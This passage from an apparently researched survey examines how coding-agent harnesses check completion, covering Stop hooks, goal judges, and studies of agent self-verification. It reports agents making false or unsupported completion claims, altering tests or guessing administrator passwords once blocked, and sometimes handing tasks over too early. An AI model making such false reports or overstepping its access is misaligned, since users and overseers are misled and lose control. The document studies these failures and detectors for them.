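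GitHub's *The agent loop* states that Copilot CLI, the company's command-line agent, makes no hidden model calls for "planning, evaluation, or completion checking". Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes the same rule in a framework for building agents of any kind, not just coding agents.

### Reasons for leaving the check out

Users rarely state *acceptance criteria*, the conditions finished work must meet. "Improve this codebase", an example from Anthropic's documentation, has no natural end point. Many exchanges aren't tasks. The model may reply without a tool call because it has finished a feature, answered a question or asked one, and the harness can't distinguish these cases by the form of the reply. This is a good reason not to run the same check after every reply, but it doesn't explain why the harness doesn't check a criterion the user did state, as in "fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

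A model can help write the success criteria for a vague request. OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests asking Codex to interview the user and draft a goal with clear success criteria. But if the model has misunderstood the request, its draft may repeat the mistake, so the user still has to read it.

Even with clear criteria, tests for new behaviour usually don't exist yet. A harness could still run the project's existing tests to catch the kind of damage to older features that built up in SWE-Milestone's continuous runs, but those tests would show little about whether the new feature works. Even this partial check needs the right test command, a working installation of the project and a way to identify tests that were failing before the agent began.

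The extra work of an outside check only partly explains why agents stop without one, because some checks add little. In the invented 150-turn run, a second model that read the final context once would add only about 1.3% to the tokens processed. Other checks take as much work as the task itself. In one sample goal from OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex moves a project to a different technology while keeping every screen visually identical. A full check would compare every screen in both versions, including those that appear only after an error or with unusual data, and reaching all of them might take longer than rewriting them.

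Checks also raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on every finding leads to unnecessary code. A reviewer that ran by default would cause these problems even for a user who only wanted a typo corrected.

Training may also contribute if it rewards work that looks complete. A person or model that judges an agent mainly by its final report could reward a confident claim about unfinished work. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* describes a setup for training mini-SWE-agent in which the harness applies the submitted changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests. The test results determine the reward, so a persuasive message doesn't affect it, though changes that pass weak tests can still be rewarded. Training affects how often models falsely claim to be finished, but it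 doesn't explain why a harness accepts those claims.

PSRL's setup also shows that an outside check is easy to add when the tests exist. The check comes right after the agent submits its work. In ordinary use, nothing checks the work at that point.

These reasons make sense for a conversation where the user reads every reply. Anthropic's guide says that Claude stops when the work "looks done" and that, unless Claude has a check to run, the user has to catch every mistake. The reasons are much less convincing for an agent that works unattended for hours on a project with good tests.

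### Rice's theorem

Some limits on checking are mathematical. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, as opposed to how its text is written.

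The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Now suppose that a checker could always decide whether a login program accepts valid logins and refuses expired ones. Let G be a login program that does this correctly, and let M be any program with an input x. From these, build a new login program, P, which handles each login in two steps:

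1. Run M on x and ignore the result.
2. Run G on the login and return its answer.

If M finishes on x, P gives the same answers as G and is correct. Otherwise, P never answers and is incorrect. The checker's verdict on P would therefore reveal whether M finishes on x. Since this holds for any M and x, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same construction works for other properties, with a small change if a program that never answers counts as having the property.

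The theorem rules out a universal checker that always gives the right verdict for any program and any description of correct behaviour, but it still allows a check for one task. For example, a harness can test whether auth.ts rejects a particular expired login within two seconds. Such a test always finishes within the time limit, though it covers only the inputs that someone chose.

A checker can also cover all inputs if it may sometimes return "unknown". The harness can treat that result as a failure, although this would reject some correct programs. Alternatively, the harness could require a formal proof along with the code, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is very hard.

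The theorem doesn't apply to criteria about the program's text. For example, one of OpenAI's sample goals is to translate a project from JavaScript to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without explicit `any` types, which switch off type checking. The compiler and a text search can check this, but a translation that passes could still be missing a feature.

Rice's theorem also assumes that someone has defined the correct behaviour exactly. Nobody has done this for most requests, so the theorem explains little about why ordinary runs end without an outside check.

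### Stop hooks

A *hook* is a check or other action that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes Stop hooks, which run whenever Claude finishes responding, at the point that the comment marks in the pseudocode. For the login example, a hook that runs a script could work as follows:

1. Claude writes that the bug is fixed and makes no tool call.
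2. Claude Code starts the script, which runs the project's tests.
3. If a test fails, the script prints the failure and returns exit code 2. Claude Code passes the printed text to the model, which continues working.
4. If every test passes, the script returns exit code 0 and the run ends.

A model can ignore an instruction to run the tests, but it can't skip the hook. It might still change the tests themselves.

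When a script can't easily check a condition, the hook can ask a model in a single call, for example, whether all the requested tasks are complete. It can also start a second agent that reads files and runs commands, by default for up to 60 seconds and 50 turns. Anthropic still describes the second-agent version as experimental.

Whoever sets up the hook supplies the condition. A user can add a hook for all of their own projects, a team can store one with the project's code, and an organisation can require one for all its staff. Plugins can also include hooks. A team could therefore write a check once and apply it to every later run, so the person making the request doesn't have to think about acceptance criteria.

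Hooks can also fail. With most kinds of hook in Claude Code, a script that crashes doesn't block the action unless someone has configured it to. If a Stop hook fails because a program is missing, the agent could therefore stop before finishing its work.

Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that blocks eight times in a row without a tool call in between. To avoid reaching that limit, Anthropic's sample script lets Claude stop if a Stop hook has already sent it back to work. A check that copied those lines would reject unfinished work only once. Codex has Stop hooks too, and the demonstration script in the source-code change *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* also blocks the first attempt to stop and allows the second.

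Without an early exit like this, a check that can never pass can keep an agent from stopping. Suppose one test was already failing because an outside service had shut down. The hook would block every attempt to stop, and the eight-block limit wouldn't apply as long as Claude made at least one tool call between attempts. With no default limit on turns or spending, the agent could keep trying to fix a test it couldn't fix until someone intervened.

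### Goals and completion judges

A hook is best for conditions that apply to many tasks. For a single task, several harnesses now let the user set a goal and keep the agent working until something judges that the goal is met. Codex introduced its `/goal` command on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Claude Code added a command of the same name on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ. The two commands look alike but differ in what decides that the work is finished.

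Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how a separate model can check whether Claude has met a goal. The user types a condition, such as all tests in one folder passing. Each time Claude finishes responding, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts. If the verdict is "met", the run ends. If it is "not yet met", Claude receives a reason and keeps working. If it is "impossible", the run ends and the harness records the goal as failed. The harness postpones the check if a subagent or a command is still running in the background. Anthropic says the cost of these calls is typically negligible.

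The judge can't run commands or open files, so it evaluates only what appears in the conversation. If Claude runs half of the tests and reports that they all pass, the judge has to detect that the output is incomplete. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify a measurable result, the command that should prove it and anything that mustn't change, such as the other test files. Users can also add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns, but the same model judges from the conversation whether the run has reached it.

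In Codex, the model that does the work also judges whether it is complete. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) explains that the harness stores the goal and its status, and gives the model a tool to mark the goal complete. If the model stops without using this tool, the harness adds a prompt and restarts the model, unless the token budget has run out. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that this prompt tells the model to match each requirement to evidence before marking the goal complete. OpenAI's guide states that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". The agent chooses and runs the checks on its own work. This *self-verification* may prevent some early stops, but it isn't an outside check.

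Self-verification can still be rigorous if the goal is precise. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company used Codex to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In one task, Codex turned each project's known vulnerabilities into search rules for Semgrep, a program that finds patterns in code. Every rule had to flag the vulnerable version but not the corrected one, so a rule that flagged everything or nothing would fail. The rules then found 11 similar patterns across several projects. The engineers recommend writing a goal as specific success criteria instead of a list of instructions, and they usually have Codex set the goal.

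In GitHub's autopilot mode, which runs Copilot CLI without supervision, the user doesn't have to write a completion condition beyond the request. If the model stops without calling a tool named `task_complete`, the harness sends it a message that the task isn't finished and that it should keep working. However, the model can mistakenly call the tool before the task is finished, which ends the run.

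Other makers use separate judges. In OpenHands' goal feature, a model scores the work, and the harness treats an unreadable verdict as "not complete". So a faulty judge causes extra work, whereas a crashed script in Claude Code can end the check. The Hermes agent from Nous Research accepts a "completion contract", written by the user or drafted by a model, and lets users add quality gates. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a test feature of another product, Managed Agents, in which a separate grader agent compares the result with a rubric and returns failed work for correction.

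| Feature | Who or what decides that the work is done | Who supplies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Stop hook | A script, a model or a second agent | User, project team, organisation or plugin maker |
| Claude Code `/goal` | A small separate model that reads the conversation | User |
| Codex `/goal` | The working model | User, or Codex working from the user's request |
| Copilot CLI autopilot | The working model | Nobody, beyond the original request |
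| OpenHands goal loop | A separate judge model | User |
| Hermes completion contract | A judge, plus any quality gates | User, or a model working from the user's text |
| Managed Agents rubric | A separate grader agent | Developer who sets up the agent |

### Absent by default

In late 2026, outside validation is absent by default, but users can make Claude Code enforce any condition that a script can test, within the limits on hooks.

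Validation can be absent even when the prompt states a clear criterion. "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" contains one, but Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI would all normally end the run when the model stopped, whether or not the tests passed. For the criterion to be checked automatically, someone has to put it into a hook or a goal. Even then, Codex's goal mode leaves the decision to the working model, and the judge in Claude Code's goal mode sees only the conversation.

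For new behaviour, writing the completion condition can be a large part of the work, and someone still has to decide what the user wants, whatever features the harness has. A default check is easier to justify when a project already has tests. Whenever an unattended agent tried to stop, the harness could run those tests and report any that had passed before the run but now failed. According to their documentation, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI leave this to the user or the model.

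## Experiments on agents checking their own work

When a harness ends the run as soon as the model stops, the user depends on the agent to check its own work. Researchers can measure how good these checks are by comparing them with hidden tests. The final score alone doesn't measure this, because it combines the agent's first attempt with its later repairs.

### The first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task. For each run they worked out whether the agent's first complete solution was correct:

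1. Three language models read the record of the run. They voted on which tool call completed the first solution and on whether the agent's next checks exposed an error.
2. The researchers repeated the recorded commands on a fresh machine, up to and including that tool call.
3. They ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the result.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first complete version was wrong. The agent ran the proof compiler, which rejected one line. The agent corrected that line, and the proof compiled. Luo and colleagues count this run as a wrong solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

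| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
| Passed checks in which the solution was correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |

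The harness's prompt didn't tell the models to check finished work, so almost all of their checks were unprompted. Checking also improved the results. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were correct, and 57.3% of runs ended with a correct solution.

Stronger models caught a smaller share of their own mistakes. GPT-5.5's first solutions were right 49% of the time, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-5.5's checks exposed an error in 50% of its wrong solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B's did so in 70%. A likely reason is that a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to find. However, GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it exposed, and Qwen3.5-9B fixed 24%.

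These figures cover only the first round of checks on the first solution, and an agent can still find a missed error later. GPT-5.5 seems to have done so often. Its first solution was correct in 49% of runs, and in another 19% it exposed an error and repaired it straight away. That adds up to 68%, but it finished 79% of runs correctly, so about four in ten of the wrong solutions that its first checks missed must have ended up correct. The 51.5% in the table measures the reliability of a first passed check and understates the reliability of a final completion claim.

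The labels add some uncertainty. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. The three labelling models were 77% to 87% accurate on 20 runs with human-corrected labels.

Training can improve how well agents check their own work. Luo and colleagues had a small model write a first solution and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They then trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench from 46.4% to 63.3%, while training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 raised it only to 55.1%. The trained models got better at writing first solutions as well as at checking them.

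### What a passed check is worth

How much a passed check should reassure a user depends on how likely the solution was to be correct beforehand (the *prior*, p). In Luo and colleagues' data, 90.3% of correct solutions passed, and so did about 38.6% of wrong ones, if the few inconclusive checks count as passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(correct, given a pass) = 0.903p / (0.903p + 0.386(1 − p))

If 30% of 1,000 solutions are correct, 271 of the 300 correct ones pass, and so do 270 of the 700 wrong ones. A solution that passes is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right.

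| Prior | After a passed check | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 2% |
| 30% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 90% | 39% |

Before checking, the ten agents' solutions had an average 32% chance of being correct, so only about half of those that passed the agents' own checks were correct. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 2.3, whereas a failure divides them by about 6. When an agent reports an error in its own work, it is usually right, so these reports deserve more trust than reports that the work is correct.

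For GPT-5.5, a pass is even weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 1.8, because half of the model's wrong solutions also pass. Yet 64% of its passes were correct, more than the average, because its first solutions were better. By the same arithmetic, if compounding errors on a long task lower the chance of a correct first solution to 10%, passing a check of average quality raises it only to 21%.

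### Checks of the wrong target

Some checks pass because they test something other than what the user needs. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a published research paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and asked them to install everything needed to run an experiment from the paper. A hidden test then ran a small version of that experiment. Five models each attempted 51 such tasks, and their pass rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%.

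Of the 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent stopped, and the rest reached a limit on time or steps. Each agent had to write a summary of the installation. In the 102 runs they ended themselves, agents reported success in 60 and partial success in another 32. Only 74 runs succeeded, and in one of those the agent reported partial success. Even if agents reported success in all the other 73, only 73 of 133 reports of success (55%) would be true among the runs that agents ended themselves. For the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the figure is at most 26 of 38 (68%).

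In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent had checked its work meaningfully, such as by running a program or training command from the project. In the other 16, it had run only a shallow check, such as loading a library or printing a help message.

In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training relatively few parameters. It installed the project's library, wrote a test around a toy model, and reported success when the test passed. The hidden test used the project's script to train a real language model for a few steps. It crashed immediately because the agent hadn't installed a package the script needs. The agent had based both the installation and its own test on the same idea of what had to work, so its test couldn't reveal the missing package. Wang and colleagues call this *self-validation drift*.

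The instructions may have encouraged weak checks, since they called for only a simple test. Time was also short, at 10 to 60 minutes per task, but the agents that reported success stopped because they considered the work finished, not because they had run out of time.

### Completion claims and the record

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for false completion claims that contradict what the agent has already seen, as distinct from honest misjudgements based on a weak check. In their benchmark, coding agents build, extend or tune other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of each run, the finished product and the feedback received during the run.

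Nine of the 61 reports (15%) conflicted with the record: 6 of the 42 on agents built from scratch and 3 of the 19 on agents tuned towards a target score. All nine were reports of completion, and none of the reports of partial failure conflicted with the record. AI agents helped to label the failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

A claim can agree with the record even when the work it describes is poor. The agents built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, so most of the uncontradicted claims probably described poor work too. In eleven of those runs, the finished products scored at least 90 on the two example cases the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A report that both visible cases passed would have been accurate but almost useless to the user.

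Telling the builder to write more cases and run its product from start to finish helped little. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on PDF translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 on making slide presentations. With three runs per condition, both differences are within ordinary variation.

Recent models still falsely claim success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, three frontier agents did so in 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed attempts. Some of these attempts ran out of budget before the agent could claim anything, so the rates are higher among failed attempts that ended with a claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents false claims in real sessions too.

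Training that rewards confident reports may also penalise honest ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a grader may rate a report that admits gaps below one that claims completeness. The paper didn't test this explanation, but it cites OpenAI, which blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

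### Working on after the tests pass

Agents also sometimes keep working after their code is already correct. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored intermediate versions of the code with the hidden tests to see when the code became correct and what the agent did next.

The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the project's own tests and had them pass in 60% of its runs in the mini-SWE-agent harness. After the tests first passed, it ran an average of 18 more commands, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80% to 87% of the runs the agent submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed.

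Further checking was reasonable in principle, because in about 30% of the runs the code still failed the hidden tests when the agent first saw tests pass. But further checking rarely helped in this harness. The agent went on to fix faulty code in only 2% to 6% of the runs in which it had seen a pass. Even when the first pass came from the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, the code was correct only 72% of the time, compared with 60% for other tests in the project.

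Yang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run once the tests had passed twice on the same code. In 386 new runs, this rule would have cut the cost by 22.8% and the share of issues fixed by 1.0 percentage point. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than two percentage points.

A second harness, SWE-agent, gave a different result. The same model with the same rule would have saved 54.2% of the cost but fixed 2.8 points fewer issues. The loss is the product of three quantities:

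loss = share of runs stopped × share of those in which the code would have changed later × net repairs per change

For SWE-agent, this is 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 0.028. In mini-SWE-agent, each later change produced about as many net repairs (0.07), but only 10% of the stopped runs would have had a later change. The late changes of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke more than they fixed, so stopping it early would have raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

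*Termination Lag* (2026) started the count at the first correct version of the code instead of the first passed test, and found a similar pattern. Agents spent 48% to 63% of their remaining steps on verification. Depending on the agent, 61% to 96% of runs ended with the correct code intact, while in 1% to 8% the agent broke it and finished with a wrong solution.

### Asking the agent or a fresh judge

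Asking an agent whether its work is finished is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the agent knows. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passed test in 439 cases, and it agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of them. When it continued, the code was already correct 61% to 72% of the time. However, the model mostly ignored the question and issued its next test command, so these replies are poor evidence of what it would conclude if it considered the question. Changing the original instructions to tell the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4%.

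The researchers also tried using the same model with an empty context as a judge. It received the issue, the code changes and the output of the passed test, and the run ended the first time the judge gave approval.

| Harness | Method | Cost saved | Change in issues fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Fresh judge | 14.0% | −0.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Two passes on the same code | 20.8% | −0.5 |
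| SWE-agent | Fresh judge | 32.5% | −2.3 |
| SWE-agent | Two passes on the same code | 54.2% | −2.8 |

In mini-SWE-agent, counting passes beat the judge outright. In SWE-agent, counting passes saved much more than the judge but lost slightly more. The judge was too cautious and called for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. All these runs used open models, with reasoning switched off where possible, so a stronger judge might do better.

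Other reviewers have made the opposite error and overestimated how often work was correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents inspected finished work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated the chance that it was correct. A GPT model's estimates averaged 73%, while the actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for a Gemini model, and 61% and 27% for a Claude model. Telling the reviewers to look for faults reduced the share of failures that they confidently rated as successes from 72% to 45%.

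What the judge and the reviewer were asked may explain part of the difference. A judge that must approve a submission can always ask for another test, while a reviewer that must give a probability can't postpone the decision. In both cases, the judgement was a poor indicator of whether the code worked.

A model judging work it didn't produce should have no attachment to it, but how much that matters is unclear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model did (a difference of −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7). The second study used writing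 instructions that a program can check, which left less room for opinion.

Even without any bias, a second copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first, but a repeat review can still add something. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured a 52.2% overlap between the faults reported in separate reviews by the same model.

Training can also improve judging. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a Qwen3-30B model distinguished successful coding runs from failed ones with 57% accuracy before special training and 78% after it, so it still misjudged more than one run in five. Anthropic's engineers also used a separate evaluator in their own harness.

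### Carrying on when the task is blocked

An agent may also need to stop because it can't finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as a read-only source folder or a missing package into 102 solvable repair tasks. For each fault, they defined what an agent must observe to know that it needs outside help. With a read-only folder, for instance, the agent must see an edit fail and then find that the system refuses to change the permissions. Eight models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps.

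When a fault could be fixed only with outside help, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, at step 7.5 on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit. In some of these runs, the agent guessed administrator passwords or altered the tests, always after it had collected that evidence.

The agents could already end a run by reporting unverified work. Giving them an additional tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, changed their behaviour considerably:

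| Measure | Without the handover tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with enough evidence of the fault | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents found the evidence as often and as early as before, so the tool mainly affected whether they acted on it. The effect varied greatly between models. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while Qwen3-Coder 30B hardly used the tool. For that model, Chen and colleagues had the harness detect revealing combinations of errors and remind the agent of them. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks. After a handover, the researchers removed the fault and let the agent continue, which raised the share of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

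Making it easier to stop also led agents to give up too early in some runs. In ten runs, the agent handed over the task without writing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

### How a weak signal causes both errors

An agent that can't distinguish finished from unfinished work will often submit faulty work if it stops at the first encouraging result. Requiring more evidence before it stops reduces these errors but makes it keep working on code that is already correct. The next table applies Luo and colleagues' average rates to several stopping rules. The last row uses a hypothetical better check that passes 99% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones.

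| Stopping rule | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One passed check | 39% | 10% |
| Two passed checks in a row | 15% | 19% |
| Three passed checks in a row | 6% | 26% |
| One pass on the better check | 5% | 1% |

Repeating a check more times reduces early stops but increases late ones, while a better check reduces both. The estimates in the second and third rows are also too optimistic because they assume the checks are independent. For example, the AdaLoRA agent would not have discovered the missing package by repeating its toy test. An agent that repeats similar tests may therefore do more work and still accept nearly as many wrong solutions.

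This would explain why Wang and colleagues' agents on DeployBench stopped too early and Yang and colleagues' agent stopped too late, although the models, harnesses and tasks also differed. A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment went on for dozens of steps even though the evidence was clear. Early stops also have other causes, such as context anxiety. When Igbinedion and colleagues extended their study to shortest-path puzzles, models that expressed concern about space again gave shorter and less accurate answers.

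### Whether the signal worsens as the context grows

If agents became worse at recognising finished work as their context filled, the two faults would reinforce each other. No published study appears to have tested this directly, but researchers could do so with Luo and colleagues' method. They could save the work at the first complete solution and let the agent continue from it several times, with its original history, with that history plus unrelated text, and with a short handover note in place of the history. Because the solution would be identical each time, any difference in the share of errors the agent caught would come from the context.

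The most closely related evidence is mixed. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in partly finished solutions. The models gave the maximum rating on significantly more problems when the prompt also contained other material. An agent with the same tendency would stop too early, but these models were not coding agents, and they had to rate their confidence without running any tests.

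*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 SWE-agent runs that failed because of the agent's edits. In 97 of them, the agent made a nearly correct edit and later spoiled it with needless refinement. This damage came later in longer runs but was no more likely, which counts against the idea that a long history makes an agent more prone to this mistake.

Compaction may make agents stop too late. In the AppWorld experiment by Min and colleagues, the model ended the run at the final step less often when it had a summary than when it had the full history. Condensed records may also affect separate judges. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tested seven models as judges of agents' runs and concluded that a judge's reliability depends partly on whether it receives the full record or a condensed one, so accuracy on the original record is not enough to establish reliability.

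Long tasks could weaken an agent's checks even if the context stayed short. In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents had to write a test that exposes a known kind of bug. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when the program reached the bug by a short path, but in 52% when the path was long. The success rate of OpenHands with Devstral 2, an open model, fell from 44% to 20%. A program that has grown over many hours of work probably contains more of these long paths, and an agent that starts with an empty context would still have to write tests that reach them.

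## What real use shows

In ordinary work, developers have no hidden tests to check an agent's claim that a task is complete. They find out whether the claim is true by using the software, sometimes much later. Evidence from real use therefore comes from logs of what developers and agents wrote to each other, and from published accounts of single long runs. Both contain failures that benchmarks miss, but neither provides a comparison of the same task at different context lengths.

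### Objections in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions. All the developers had chosen to make their logs public.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled each episode with one or more kinds of problem.

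| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% |
| Faulty code | 17.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% |

In a typical case of inaccurate self-reporting, the agent writes that a test or deployment succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it didn't. The 22.6% is a share of the objections, not of all sessions or completion claims, so users can't infer from it how often to expect a false report.

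Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. Because the total fell, there may still have been fewer false reports per message. Command-line sessions also became more common, and inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of episodes in those sessions (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). The share also rose within each kind of session, but not by a statistically significant amount. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents have become more prone to false reports.

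Developers did most of the visible checking. The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The 3.0% figure understates self-correction because the data include only episodes in which the developer complained, and developers would usually not complain about an error the agent had already fixed.

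Tang and colleagues also attributed 4.3% of episodes to lost context, as when an agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. This is the field data's closest measure of context degradation, but it is a poor one. They put another 36.5% of episodes in a residual category for failures to follow a clear instruction, and some of those instructions may have been far back in a long context. The model's labels for causes also matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

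### False claims in work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines agents' work reports in two samples. The first consists of episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The researchers could classify 339 such claims. For the second, they drew 435 work reports at random from other SWE-chat sessions and checked the claims against the record of the work.

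Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. Many of these errors were less serious than falsely reporting that a task was complete. In one session, an agent created four to-do files and reported that pending items had risen from 6 to 14, although the correct total was 10.

Among the 339 admitted claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, in three main ways:

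- In 110 claims, the agent reported complete work although a required part was missing.
- In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle.
- In 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.

The 69.3% figure describes claims that a developer noticed and challenged. It can't be applied to the random sample, because a missing feature is easier to notice than a wrong technical explanation.

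An agent can falsely report that a task is complete even when every test passes. In one case, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request (a set of changes proposed for a project) that came from a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository instead of the branch in the fork that the pull request used. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, before it found the mistake and uploaded the work to the fork.

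The tests were real and the code may have been fine. A Stop hook that ran the same 225 tests would have let the agent stop. Checking whether the pull request contained the new commit would have caught the error, but the agent did this only after the developer complained.

Handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). The recorded time excludes the gaps in which the developer was reading, testing or writing the next message, so how much time developers spent in total is unknown. The figures also exclude false claims that nobody noticed, which may do more harm.

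### Who is in the data

Both studies depend on developers who publish their logs. These developers are probably early adopters, and their public projects may differ from company code, which has its own tests and release procedures. SWE-chat may have no logs of sessions whose results the developer abandoned, which would hide some of the worst failures. Tang and colleagues' episodes also leave out cases where developers repaired the agent's work without saying so. But people who log their sessions may give agents harder work than most users do, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

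The two studies aren't independent, because the second takes all its sessions from SWE-chat and its admitted claims from Tang and colleagues' labels. Claude models also wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat. The 37.2% therefore describes one set of reports, mostly by one company's models, and isn't a general error rate for coding agents.

### A detector for false claims

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record of the work that preceded it. It receives the categories of error found among the admitted claims, picks out each checkable claim, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and record and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

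Recall is the share of false or unsupported claims that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The published rates imply that 484 of those claims were false or unsupported, which gives the following counts.

| | FaithDetector | Same model, simple question |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
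| False or unsupported claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |
| Recall | 87% | 60% |
| Precision | 91% | 79% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, but the simple question didn't. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged the agent for not confirming that a file existed after running an installation command that normally creates it.

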